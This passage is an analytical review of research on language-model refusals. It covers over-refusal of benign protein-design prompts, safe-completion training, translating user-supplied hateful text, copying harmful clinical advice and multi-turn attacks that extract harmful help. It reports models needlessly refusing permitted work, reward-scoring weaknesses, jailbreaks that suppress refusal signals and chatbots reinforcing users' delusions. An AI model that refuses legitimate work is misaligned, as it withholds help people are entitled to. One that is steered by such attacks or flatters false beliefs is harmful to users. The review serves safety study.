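A model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. Researchers can average the hidden states for each of two groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction. In a method called steering, they can add this direction to the hidden states while the model runs and see how its behavior changes.

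Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined hidden states at the last token of the user's message and at the last of the fixed tokens that a chat system adds between the message and the reply.

The analysis focused mainly on the model's mistakes, which were harmful prompts that it answered and harmless prompts that it refused. At the end of the user's message, the hidden states for the harmful prompts that it answered resembled those for other harmful prompts. By the end of the tokens added after the message, they resembled those for harmless prompts that it answered. The harmless prompts that it refused showed the opposite pattern. So the hidden states mainly reflected whether the prompt was harmful at the first position, the end of the message, and whether the model was about to refuse at the second, the end of the added tokens.

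Removing the added tokens also made the models refuse harmful prompts less often. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9%, Llama 2 7B's from 100% to 85.3%, and Qwen2 7B's from 98% to 81.3%.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects. They took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering the model toward harmfulness tended to change its answer from "no", which is correct, to "yes", while steering it toward refusal left the answer at "no". This suggests that the two directions represent different things.

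Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A model can therefore comply with a request even when its hidden states represent the request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal has more than one direction. The researchers calculated 11 directions, for cases ranging from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal,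 such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information.

Both studies used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may work differently. Both also sorted replies into refusals and non-refusals. This method can't show whether a model gradually leaves out more detail as requests get more dangerous, so refusal would look somewhat all-or-nothing however the models worked.

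### When refusal doesn't follow the risk

*RefusalBench* tests what triggers refusals, using 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The task stays the same within each set, but the protein changes. For example, the benign prompt in one set asks for a molecule that binds to a human protein. The borderline prompt asks for one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use prompt asks for one that binds to a toxin the US government regulates as a potential weapon. All three are framed as legitimate research.

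The researchers sent every prompt to 19 models five times. These are the refusal rates for eight of the models, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Dual-use minus benign (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
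| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 |

GPT-5.5 refused over half of the benign prompts, which is striking. It refused borderline prompts slightly less often, but the 6-point gap could be due to chance, since there were only 47 prompts at each level.

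The last column shows how well a model's refusals separate the riskiest prompts from the safest. Kimi K2.6 has the highest refusal rate but barely separates them, while Grok 4.20 separates them best with a much lower rate. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 on this measure. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 usually answered, 21 of them benign. It couldn't improve on the dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

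Refusals depended on the type of task as well as the protein. At the borderline level, Anthropic's four models refused every prompt in seven of the eight types of task, and 35% in the eighth, writing code to analyze biological data.

Most of the models with high refusal rates at least recognized openly harmful requests. On a separate set of 15 clearly harmful requests, seven models refused every time, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 tries.

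A content filter on the service produced all of the refusals from Anthropic's models on those 15 prompts. Whether a request is refused can therefore depend partly on something outside the model, and these refusal rates describe a whole product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. One product could therefore block a request that the other answers.

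In *RefusalBench*, models refused more as the risk rose, but the answers they did give were no more likely to be partial or evasive. Across all the models, the refusal rate rose from 20.0% on benign prompts to 41.8% on dual-use prompts, while partial or evasive answers fell from 18.0% to 13.5% of all replies. Among replies that weren't refusals, the share of partial or evasive answers was about 23% for both types of prompt. This is an average over very different models, and the dual-use replies that weren't refusals come mostly from models that seldom refuse anything.

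### Training a model on the safety of its answer

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem OpenAI wanted to fix. The researchers gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was worded a little more suspiciously. The information would have been equally dangerous in both cases, but o3's training had focused on what the user seemed to intend.

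Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead. It has two stages.

In the first stage, the developers collect examples of good answers. They give a reasoning model a prompt together with OpenAI's written policy for that subject and tell it to consult the policy before answering. Another model removes unsafe answers. The developers then train the new model on the remaining examples without showing it the policy, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. The examples teach it to choose among three kinds of response:

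- **Direct answer:** if the request is harmless, answer it fully.
- **Safe completion:** if a full answer would be risky, give general information and leave out the details that someone could act on.
- **Refusal with redirection:** if even a partial answer would be unsafe, decline, briefly explain why and suggest something else.

In the second stage, the model practices on safety-related prompts, and two other models score each reply from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 if the reply follows the policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between if the violation is minor. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it helps in another way, such as by offering a good alternative. The reward is

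*r* = *h* × *s*

and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

Take the earlier question about making a poisonous gas from household products. With invented scores, four possible replies might come out like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete recipe | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A one-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A refusal with advice on storing cleaning products safely | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
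| The same advice with one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The recipe gets zero because the developers multiply the two scores, however useful it would be to the person asking. If they added the scores instead, the recipe would get 1.0, almost as much as the 1.1 for the one-line refusal. The one-line refusal does badly under multiplication because it is safe but nearly useless. Training that rewarded only correct refusals would not favor the safety advice over the one-line refusal.

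The last row shows a possible weakness. The reply with a risky detail narrowly beats the safe one because its extra helpfulness outweighs the small safety penalty. A slightly unsafe reply wins whenever its helpfulness exceeds the safe reply's helpfulness divided by *s* (here, 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875). Whether this happens in practice depends on how harshly the safety model scores small violations. If it does, training could replace some refusals with mild failures.

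OpenAI also changed the rules for requests about crime. The old policy was to refuse any request that sought instructions or advice for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. Under the new policy, a reply is unsafe if it would make a harmful act meaningfully easier. The model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not a usable guide. If the user says they want to hurt someone, it should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

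### Comparing the two kinds of training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair had the same design and training, except that one model learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. The second pair was o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5. These are real products, but they differ in many other ways, so safe completion may not explain all of the difference in their results.

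The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. About two thirds concerned illegal activity, and the rest involved hate, sexual content or sensitive information. Each model wrote four replies to each prompt. A reasoning model then labeled every prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, and judged whether each reply was safe.

In the controlled pair, safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three types of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

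Safe replies also became more helpful. The largest change in the controlled pair was on malicious prompts, where their average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a reply that only educates the user about safety scores 2, and a partial answer or useful alternative scores 3. Much of the gain on malicious prompts could therefore come from better refusals, without the model giving any more of what the user asked for.

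Safe completion hasn't solved the problem of needless refusals. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, refused 57.9% of the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*.

#### How bad were the unsafe replies?

The researchers also had a model grade the harm in each reply as negligible, low, moderate or high. The grade combines how bad the possible harm is with how likely it is, whereas Microsoft's scale is mostly based on what a text contains. A reply that is unpleasant to read but unlikely to hurt anyone should therefore get a low grade.

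In both pairs, the unsafe replies from the model with safe-completion training were less severe. Yuan and colleagues looked more closely at 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies to these, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% and 3.7%, respectively), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

For 2,000 of the prompts about illegal activity, three to five human reviewers checked the results by comparing the two replies from each pair of models, without knowing which model had written which. They rated each reply as unsafe, borderline unsafe, borderline safe or safe, using their own judgment and not OpenAI's policy.

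| | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, reviewers gave the lowest rating, unsafe, to the safe-completion model's replies 33% less often than to the other model's. They rated GPT-5's replies unsafe 50% less often than o3's. These are relative reductions, so a 50% reduction could mean a fall from 8% of replies to 4%.

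### Fewer severe failures, or just more mild ones?

Both 42.7% and 14.7% are shares of the unsafe replies, so the drop doesn't by itself prove that GPT-5 gave fewer dangerous answers. The share can also fall if a model gives many more mildly unsafe replies.

Suppose two models each write 1,000 replies. The old model produces 100 unsafe replies, 43 of which are moderately or highly harmful. The new model also produces 43 replies harmful at that level, plus 250 milder failures. They make up 14.7% (43 / 293) of its unsafe replies, compared with 43% for the old model. The new model's failures look much milder on average, even though it produces just as many moderately or highly harmful replies and nearly three times as many unsafe replies overall.

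To rule this out, we need the share of all replies that are seriously harmful:

P(serious) = P(unsafe) × P(serious | unsafe)

Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5 was also substantially safer than o3 overall on the biology prompts, so P(unsafe) fell too. GPT-5 therefore didn't get its better figure by adding mild failures. If P(unsafe) had stayed the same, the share of all replies with moderate or high harm would have fallen by 1 − 14.7 / 42.7, or about 66%. Because P(unsafe) fell, the actual reduction must have been larger, if the grader's labels are right.

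The human ratings support the same conclusion, since the 33% and 50% reductions are in clearly unsafe replies as a share of all replies. The ratings also suggest that the failures became milder, but by a smaller amount. If borderline unsafe replies count as failures, the failure rate fell from 13% to 10% in the controlled pair and from 15% to 10% between o3 and GPT-5. The share of failures that reviewers rated clearly unsafe therefore fell by roughly an eighth in the controlled pair and a quarter in the other. Most of the reduction in clearly unsafe replies came from fewer failures of any kind. These estimates are rough because the published rates are rounded. They cover illegal activity in general, so they don't contradict the larger change on biology prompts.

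Added mild failures are a more serious possibility in the controlled pair. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably low in severity. That would fit the weakness in the reward, which can score a reply with a small violation above a completely safe one, but they didn't test this explanation.

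In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues repeat the severity analysis for all replies, safe and unsafe, and report that safe completion still shifted replies from more severe categories to less severe ones. So the model probably made somewhat more mistakes on these openly malicious requests, but fewer serious ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many mild failures one would accept to avoid a severe one.

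The evidence that safe completion reduces severe failures is fairly good, because it comes from a controlled comparison, and human raters who didn't know which model was which agreed with the automatic graders. But OpenAI ran the study on its own models and prompts. It also graded the severity of the replies but not of the prompts, so the study can't show how often a reply was more harmful than its prompt.

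### Do more capable models fail worse?

A more capable model could do more damage when its safeguards fail, because it can provide more information and better instructions. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 recent models. It scored each model from 0 to 1 for how harmful its outputs were, and overall scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70.

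The evidence for their conclusion that harmfulness grows with capability is weak. The correlation between a model's harmfulness score and its rating on a public leaderboard was 0.35, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.149) and would mean that capability accounts for only about 12% of the variation in harmfulness between models. There was better evidence that more capable models produced a wider range of harmful content (correlation 0.55, *p* = 0.018).

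Across five sizes of Qwen 3.5, harmfulness appears to rise in a single step rather than steadily with model size. The versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 0.45 and 0.40, while the three larger ones scored between 0.61 and 0.66. The largest, with 122 billion parameters, scored slightly lower than the one with 27 billion.

The scoring is also uncertain. Half of each model's score came from an automatic grader and half from how often another model rated its outputs as more harmful than its rivals' outputs. The two halves agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. Scores also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams but 0.47 on dehumanizing content.

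These findings don't conflict with OpenAI's. Ma and colleagues collected only harmful outputs, so their scores measure how bad a model's failures can be, not how often they happen. Yuan and colleagues studied real user prompts, on which GPT-5 failed less often and less severely than o3 despite being more capable. Safety training could make failures rarer and milder in ordinary use while leaving the model able to produce much worse output if someone bypasses that training.

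### What developers report about newer models

The main results developers report for more recent models are mostly rates of safe replies, which don't show how severe the unsafe ones are.

Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless replies for Claude Opus 5, which also has one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. But a harmless rate doesn't measure severity, so a model that scores 99% could be making trivial or very dangerous mistakes in the other 1% of its replies.

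Anthropic reports that its filters blocked about 55% fewer requests for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop was about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean most of the blocks it removed had been unnecessary.

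When Fable blocks a request, another Claude model replies instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. That reply might be a full answer, a partial one or a refusal, so the number of blocks doesn't measure how much help people received.

OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless requests. OpenAI says both improvements extend to "high-severity scenarios", in which the danger comes from the wider context and not from an explicit request. "High-severity" describes the scenarios rather than the model's answers, so a model could handle more of them safely and still give equally dangerous answers when it fails.

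## What happens when harmful text is supplied for an ordinary task?

Models often comply when a user asks them to translate, summarize or otherwise process hateful or violent text. In one large test, they produced harmful translations of about half the harmful passages. By comparison, only 12.8% of harmful prompts in Hu and colleagues' study got a harmful reply. Most of the harm in these translations and summaries comes from the user's text, so it is debatable whether the model has done anything wrong.

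In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on nine models. They first had an uncensored model, trained to comply with any request, write answers to harmful questions. They kept the 1,357 answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, in ten categories of hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Two people read 400 of these answers and agreed that all were harmful.

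The researchers then combined every passage with each of nine tasks, which gave 12,213 requests for each model. They labeled the replies with the same moderation tool, which agreed with people about 81% of the time on a sample of 600. The table shows how many of the nine tasks produced a harmful reply, on average, per passage.

| Model | All passages | Hate | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.04 | 1.32 | 5.81 |
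| Qwen3 | 3.94 | 1.72 | 5.98 |
| Vicuna | 3.87 | 1.36 | 5.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.50 | 1.88 | 7.19 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.20 | 1.38 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.91 | 0.25 | 3.61 |
| Gemma | 1.06 | 0.01 | 4.09 |
| Llama 2 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.56 |

Llama 3's score of 0.18 harmful replies per passage is equivalent to about one in every 50 requests. Chu and colleagues also give its average rate as 4.3%, which would mean 0.39 harmful replies per passage. The two figures can't both be right, but Llama 3 has the lowest rate with either one.

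Newer models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, gave harmful replies to 35.5% of the requests, compared with 21.7% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024.

Every model did much better with hate than with graphic violence. Hate also had the lowest persistence in Hu and colleagues' study, probably for a similar reason. The moderation tool's violence categories cover any text that depicts death or injury, including a lot of war reporting and crime fiction. A model that refused to handle such text would be useless to many people, whereas there are fewer good reasons to improve a racist rant.

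A machine wrote the passages, so they might not resemble what people paste into a chatbot. To check this, Chu and colleagues compared 184 harmful posts from 4chan with machine-rewritten versions of them, and the results were nearly identical. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 3.27 on the real posts and 3.20 on the rewritten ones. The requests were still artificial, and Chu and colleagues warn against treating the rates as estimates for real use.

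### Harm that the model copies and harm that it adds

A harmful translation reproduces what the user supplied, while a harmful continuation may contain something new. To tell these apart, Chu and colleagues scored each harmful reply for groundedness, which is how far its content comes from the supplied text. The scale runs from 1 (ungrounded) to 5 (fully grounded). These are the averages across the nine models:

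| Task | Harmful replies | Groundedness of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the passage into Chinese | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Summarize it in detail | 40.0% | 4.96 |
| Explain it with examples | 35.2% | 4.94 |
| Write a story based on it | 32.5% | 4.75 |
| Polish it | 31.9% | 4.94 |
| Extend it | 26.8% | 4.84 |
| Suggest ways to spread it to the public | 14.5% | 4.65 |
| Write posts about an invented ethnic group in its style | 9.5% | 3.02 |
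| Write posts about that group on its topic | 7.1% | 3.19 |

Models were much more likely to pass on harm from the user than to write harmful text of their own. Translating, summarizing and polishing produced about half of the harmful replies, while the two kinds of posts produced only about 7%. These shares come from adding up the rates for each task, which is possible because every task used the same passages.

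Translation leaves a model the least room to make a text milder. The model can refuse, but if it softens the passage, the translation is wrong. When summarizing, it can report that the writer insults immigrants without repeating the insults, which may be why summaries were harmful less often. Qwen3 gave a harmful reply for 95.6% of passages when translating and 74.0% when summarizing. The translations were in Chinese, so part of this difference could also come from how accurately the moderation tool classifies Chinese text.

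The groundedness score for extensions is surprisingly high for a task that asks the model to add content. Either the models mostly repeated the passage, or the scoring didn't capture what they added. The scores came from Mistral 7B, an older 7-billion-parameter model. A reply that copied 300 harmful words and added one dangerous sentence might still score close to 5. High groundedness is therefore good evidence that most of the content came from the user, but only weak evidence that the model added nothing harmful.

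GPT-5.2's extensions of harmful text had the lowest groundedness score of any model, at 4.14. It probably added more of its own material than the other models did, though the score doesn't measure whether the additions were harmful. The user had asked for more text, so these additions differ from unsolicited elaboration like that in the thumbscrew example.

The clearest case of added harm came from Gemini 3 Pro. When it was asked to write posts about the invented ethnic group in the style of the passage, 41.4% of its replies were harmful. Average groundedness was only 1.78, meaning that Gemini had written most of the harmful content itself.

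Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless, but the last three in the table don't seem to be. Asking for posts about an ethnic group in the style of a hateful passage is asking for hate speech, even if the group is fictional. Asking how to spread a harmful passage to the public is no better, and GPT-5.2 gave a harmful reply to 17.9% of those requests.

In a smaller experiment, Chu and colleagues had six of the older models write posts based on 94 hate passages. They told each model either to use only the supplied passage or to draw on its own knowledge as well. Limiting the models to the passage raised the rate of harmful replies by 32 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 23 for Vicuna, 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave no harmful replies under either instruction.

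Chu and colleagues conclude that models filter their own knowledge more strictly than the user's text. A simpler explanation is that a model given only a hateful passage to work from has no milder material to use. Either way, letting these models add more of their own material made the replies less harmful.

### An early sign in ChatGPT

*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found that the link between a prompt's toxicity and its reply's toxicity depends on the task. The researchers used Perspective API to score 52,002 everyday prompts and GPT-4's replies, then calculated the correlation between the scores for each type of task.

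| Task | Correlation | Average toxicity of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests | 0.416 | 0.023 |
| Translation | 0.392 | 0.024 |
| Questions about English | 0.332 | 0.031 |
| Creative writing | 0.313 | 0.036 |
| Real-world problems | 0.275 | 0.021 |
| Coding | 0.261 | 0.018 |
| Recommendations | 0.180 | 0.022 |

The correlation was strongest for information requests and translation, where the prompt largely determines what the reply is about. It was weaker for creative writing and weakest for recommendations.

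Replies to creative writing requests were also the most toxic on average. A mild request can produce a toxic reply if the user wants something nasty, such as an alliterative insult. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a prompt's toxicity does not reliably predict the reply's toxicity.

Only 13 of the 52,002 pairs had a toxicity score above 0.5, so the correlations mostly reflect small differences between inoffensive texts. The correlations are consistent with the later results on copied harm, but nobody could have predicted from them how a model would handle a page of violent threats.

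### Telling the model to check first

Chu and colleagues also tested whether models would stop if told to look for a problem. They asked the same six older models to translate the 94 hate passages, and this time people labeled the replies. When told to check the passage for violations before starting, five of the six models gave harmful replies less than 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%.

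The models also acted on their own judgments more than 93% of the time, refusing after they judged a passage harmful and going ahead after they judged it harmless. Chu and colleagues infer that the models can recognize harmful text but don't always check for it, which makes them "unwitting accomplices".

That may be part of the explanation, but an instruction to look for violations also suggests that the user wants the model to refuse if it finds any. A model that translates a hateful passage without comment may have recognized the hate and carried on because the user wanted a translation. The research on hidden states described earlier found that models can comply with requests they internally represent as harmful.

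The experiment included no harmless passages, so it doesn't show how often a check on translations would wrongly stop them. A check that stops 95% of hateful translations would be a poor trade-off if it also stopped a large share of history essays and police reports. Chu and colleagues also didn't report results for newer models such as GPT-5.2.

Real documents often mix harmful and harmless text, which makes them harder to screen. In inputs of about 1,000 tokens, reducing the share of harmful text from 100% to 10% raised the rate of harmful translations by 29 to 49 percentage points for four of the six models.

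Some separate filters had the same weakness. Chu and colleagues placed each hate passage among three news stories and screened the whole text with Llama Guard 2 before it reached the model. GPT-5.2 still produced harmful translations in 95.7% of cases. With OpenAI's moderation tool instead, the rate was at most 5.3% for every model. Checking the text in chunks of up to 300 words helped every filter that had let through a lot of harmful text.

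A filter can only block requests, so without one GPT-5.2 would have translated at least 95.7% of these mixed documents. Whether that is alarming depends on whether a model should refuse to translate a long document because one paragraph is hateful.

### Should a model refuse to translate harmful text?

Chu and colleagues think a model should refuse an ordinary task when the text supplied for it is harmful. They argue that a morally conscious person who found harmful material in such a task would stop immediately and report it. They cite the code of ethics of an international translators' association, which they say requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also cite the case of Mehanna, whom a US court convicted of providing material support to Al Qaeda. His activities included translating extremist books and videos into English for a website.

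These examples support a narrower rule than the one Chu and colleagues propose. Mehanna's crime was supporting Al Qaeda, and translation was one of the ways he did it. A court interpreter who translates the same video for a jury is not supporting Al Qaeda.

Many people need faithful translations of harmful text. A content moderator can't decide whether to remove a threat without knowing what it says. A journalist covering a militia has to read its leaflets, and a researcher studying online hate has to read hateful posts. A refusal stops their work, and a softened translation could be worse because it would mislead them.

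One of the test's ten categories is statements by people who are hurting themselves or intend to. A parent who finds such a message in a language they can't read urgently needs an accurate translation, but the study would count it as a harmful reply.

To compare real and machine-written text, Chu and colleagues had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan, a task that an assistant following their own rule would have refused.

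One paper maintains that needless refusal wasn't an issue in its study because the passages were severe and had no educational framing. But a passage usually doesn't show why someone wants it translated. For example, a moderator and a person who plans to send a threat could both paste in the same text.

Translation could still add to the harm, because it makes a text available to new readers. Chu and colleagues give the example of a model translating a guide to bullying into French, which could lead to harm in French-speaking communities. The argument is stronger for working instructions. Someone with a weapons manual in a language they can't read doesn't yet have the information in it, so a translation could provide substantial uplift.

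#### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's policy is nearly the opposite of what Chu and colleagues recommend. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a description of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to comply with limited requests to transform text that the user supplies, even if the result would normally be prohibited. Models may translate, paraphrase, summarize or classify the text, or correct its grammar.

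OpenAI reasons that a user who already has a text gains little from a transformed version, especially since many other tools can translate or check spelling. This partly addresses the worry about the weapons manual, because ordinary translation software could probably translate it too. OpenAI also mentions legitimate uses such as content moderation and annotation.

The permission has limits:

- The model must not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details.
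- It must not clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful or illegal activities.
- The user has to supply the text itself, since a title or a link isn't enough.
- Other policies still apply. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, a summary of an earlier version, notes that models must not transform sexual content involving minors.

This version of the Spec dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update in August 2026 and don't mention any change to this rule, so it probably still stands.

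Under this rule, many of the harmful translations and summaries in Chu and colleagues' test would be what OpenAI wanted. The rule was already in the Spec by February 2025, about ten months before the date of the GPT-5.2 version they tested. Some of GPT-5.2's apparent decline since GPT-4 Turbo could therefore be deliberate. Nobody has tested this, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

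GPT-5.2's other results look worse under the same rule. The model gave harmful replies to 35.4% of the requests to extend a passage, a task that calls for new material. Any harmful material it added would break the rule, even if the rest of the reply followed the user's text closely.

For most of the passages in the test, OpenAI's position seems more reasonable, because a faithful translation has many good uses and adds nothing to the original. The position is weakest when the passage gives detailed dangerous instructions that the user couldn't otherwise read. The test would be more useful if it reported translated instructions separately from translated insults, and harm copied from the prompt separately from harm added by the model, instead of giving a single rate of harmful replies.

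### When copying defeats the purpose

In other tasks, the user wants the model's own judgment, and repeating harmful material is plainly a failure. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 61 cases based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case records. It gave 21 versions of eight models a description of each patient and a clinician's reasoning, and asked for an independent analysis.

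In the harmful condition, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis and recommended next steps that could delay care or injure the patient. Other clinicians graded each step by the worst harm it might cause, from mild harm to death. The researchers ran every case 20 times on each model and counted how many of the harmful steps the model repeated.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
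|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The middle column makes the models look worse than they would in a single conversation, because 20 runs give a model 20 chances to repeat a step.

On average, the models repeated the most dangerous steps less often. In 14 of the 21 versions, the share of steps repeated fell with every increase in severity. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting repeated 59.3% of the mild steps and 25.9% of the potentially fatal ones. The drop was much smaller for GPT-4o, from 89.8% to 77.8%. The published percentages imply only 27 potentially fatal steps, so small differences between models at that level mean little.

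The models may have been more careful when more was at stake. The most dangerous steps may also have been more obviously wrong, while a step that risks only mild harm could be a routine test that many doctors would order. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

Models also repeated some harmful steps that they would have suggested without seeing the clinician's reasoning. Lopez and colleagues measured how often each model suggested these steps before it saw that reasoning. Seeing it raised GPT-4o's overlap with the clinician's harmful steps by 34.2 percentage points, but raised the overlap for the Gemini 3 Pro versions by about half a point at most. Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting still repeated 39.0% of the mild steps at least once, so it would probably have suggested many of them anyway.

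When the clinician's reasoning was sound, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone, partly because they could copy it from the clinician's list. They would lose this gain if they ignored the clinician altogether.

Simple warnings reduced the copying while preserving that benefit. The researchers told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was inexperienced, unsure or both. With these warnings, the models repeated 1.2% of moderately harmful steps in more than half of the runs, down from 24.2%. For potentially fatal steps, the share fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%, and the number that GPT-5 repeated at least once was sometimes higher with a warning.

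## Does harm build up over a conversation?

Harm builds up in some conversations. Models that refuse a dangerous request made outright often help with the same aim when the user works toward it over several turns. Judging from chat logs, users and chatbots can also strengthen each other's false beliefs. Hostility is less likely to build up, because chatbots usually respond calmly to insults.

Comparing one prompt with one reply can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Each reply may be only slightly worse than the message before it, or harmful only in combination with earlier replies.

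### Malicious projects

Guo and colleagues built a test called HarmAmp to compare stating a harmful aim in full in one request with pursuing it over several turns. They tested three models on 132 such aims. Another model, Qwen3-14B, played the user, following a written plan for each aim and adapting its messages to the replies it got.

The harm score is the percentage of conversations in which the WildGuard grader judged that the tested model gave a harmful answer. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

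| Model | One direct request | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9% (13) | 86.4% (114) |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.8% (1) | 42.4% (56) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% (0) | 14.4% (19) |

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the increase. The plans averaged about four steps. If each of four replies had an independent 9.85% chance of being harmful, about 34% of Llama's conversations would contain a harmful reply. The actual rate was 86%. For Qwen3 4B, the same calculation gives 3%, while the actual rate was 42%.

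A conversation with one mildly harmful reply scores the same as one in which the user gets everything they wanted. Despite the test's name, the score doesn't measure uplift, because nobody checked what a person could do with the answers.

Guo and colleagues also chose or rewrote the aims so that each needed several stages of work and more help than a web search would give. That makes sense for studying long projects, but the gap would probably be smaller for simple requests. The simulated users add uncertainty too, because real people might give up sooner or be more inventive than a model following a plan.

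The high rates don't seem to depend on one source of scenarios. With aims adapted from AgentHarm, an independent set of harmful tasks, the multi-turn scores were 73.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 38.5% for Qwen3 4B. But all three models are small, and the largest current models may do better.

One possible remedy is to have a filter read the whole conversation instead of just the latest message. Guo and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which sent the model a warning whenever it flagged something. Llama's harm score fell from 86.4% to 29.6%, but its rate of needless refusal in harmless conversations rose from 8.9% to 55.5%. They also trained their own monitor on simulated conversations to steer replies as a conversation develops. It cut the harm score to 9.9% and raised needless refusals to only 11.6%.

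### False beliefs

A user can also end up in a harmful conversation without intending any harm. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that a vulnerable person and a chatbot can form a feedback loop. The person voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the person becomes more certain. That certainty shows in the person's next messages, which draw further agreement. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

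Hu and colleagues' severity scale has no category for delusions, so it would miss most of this.

#### Simulated paranoia

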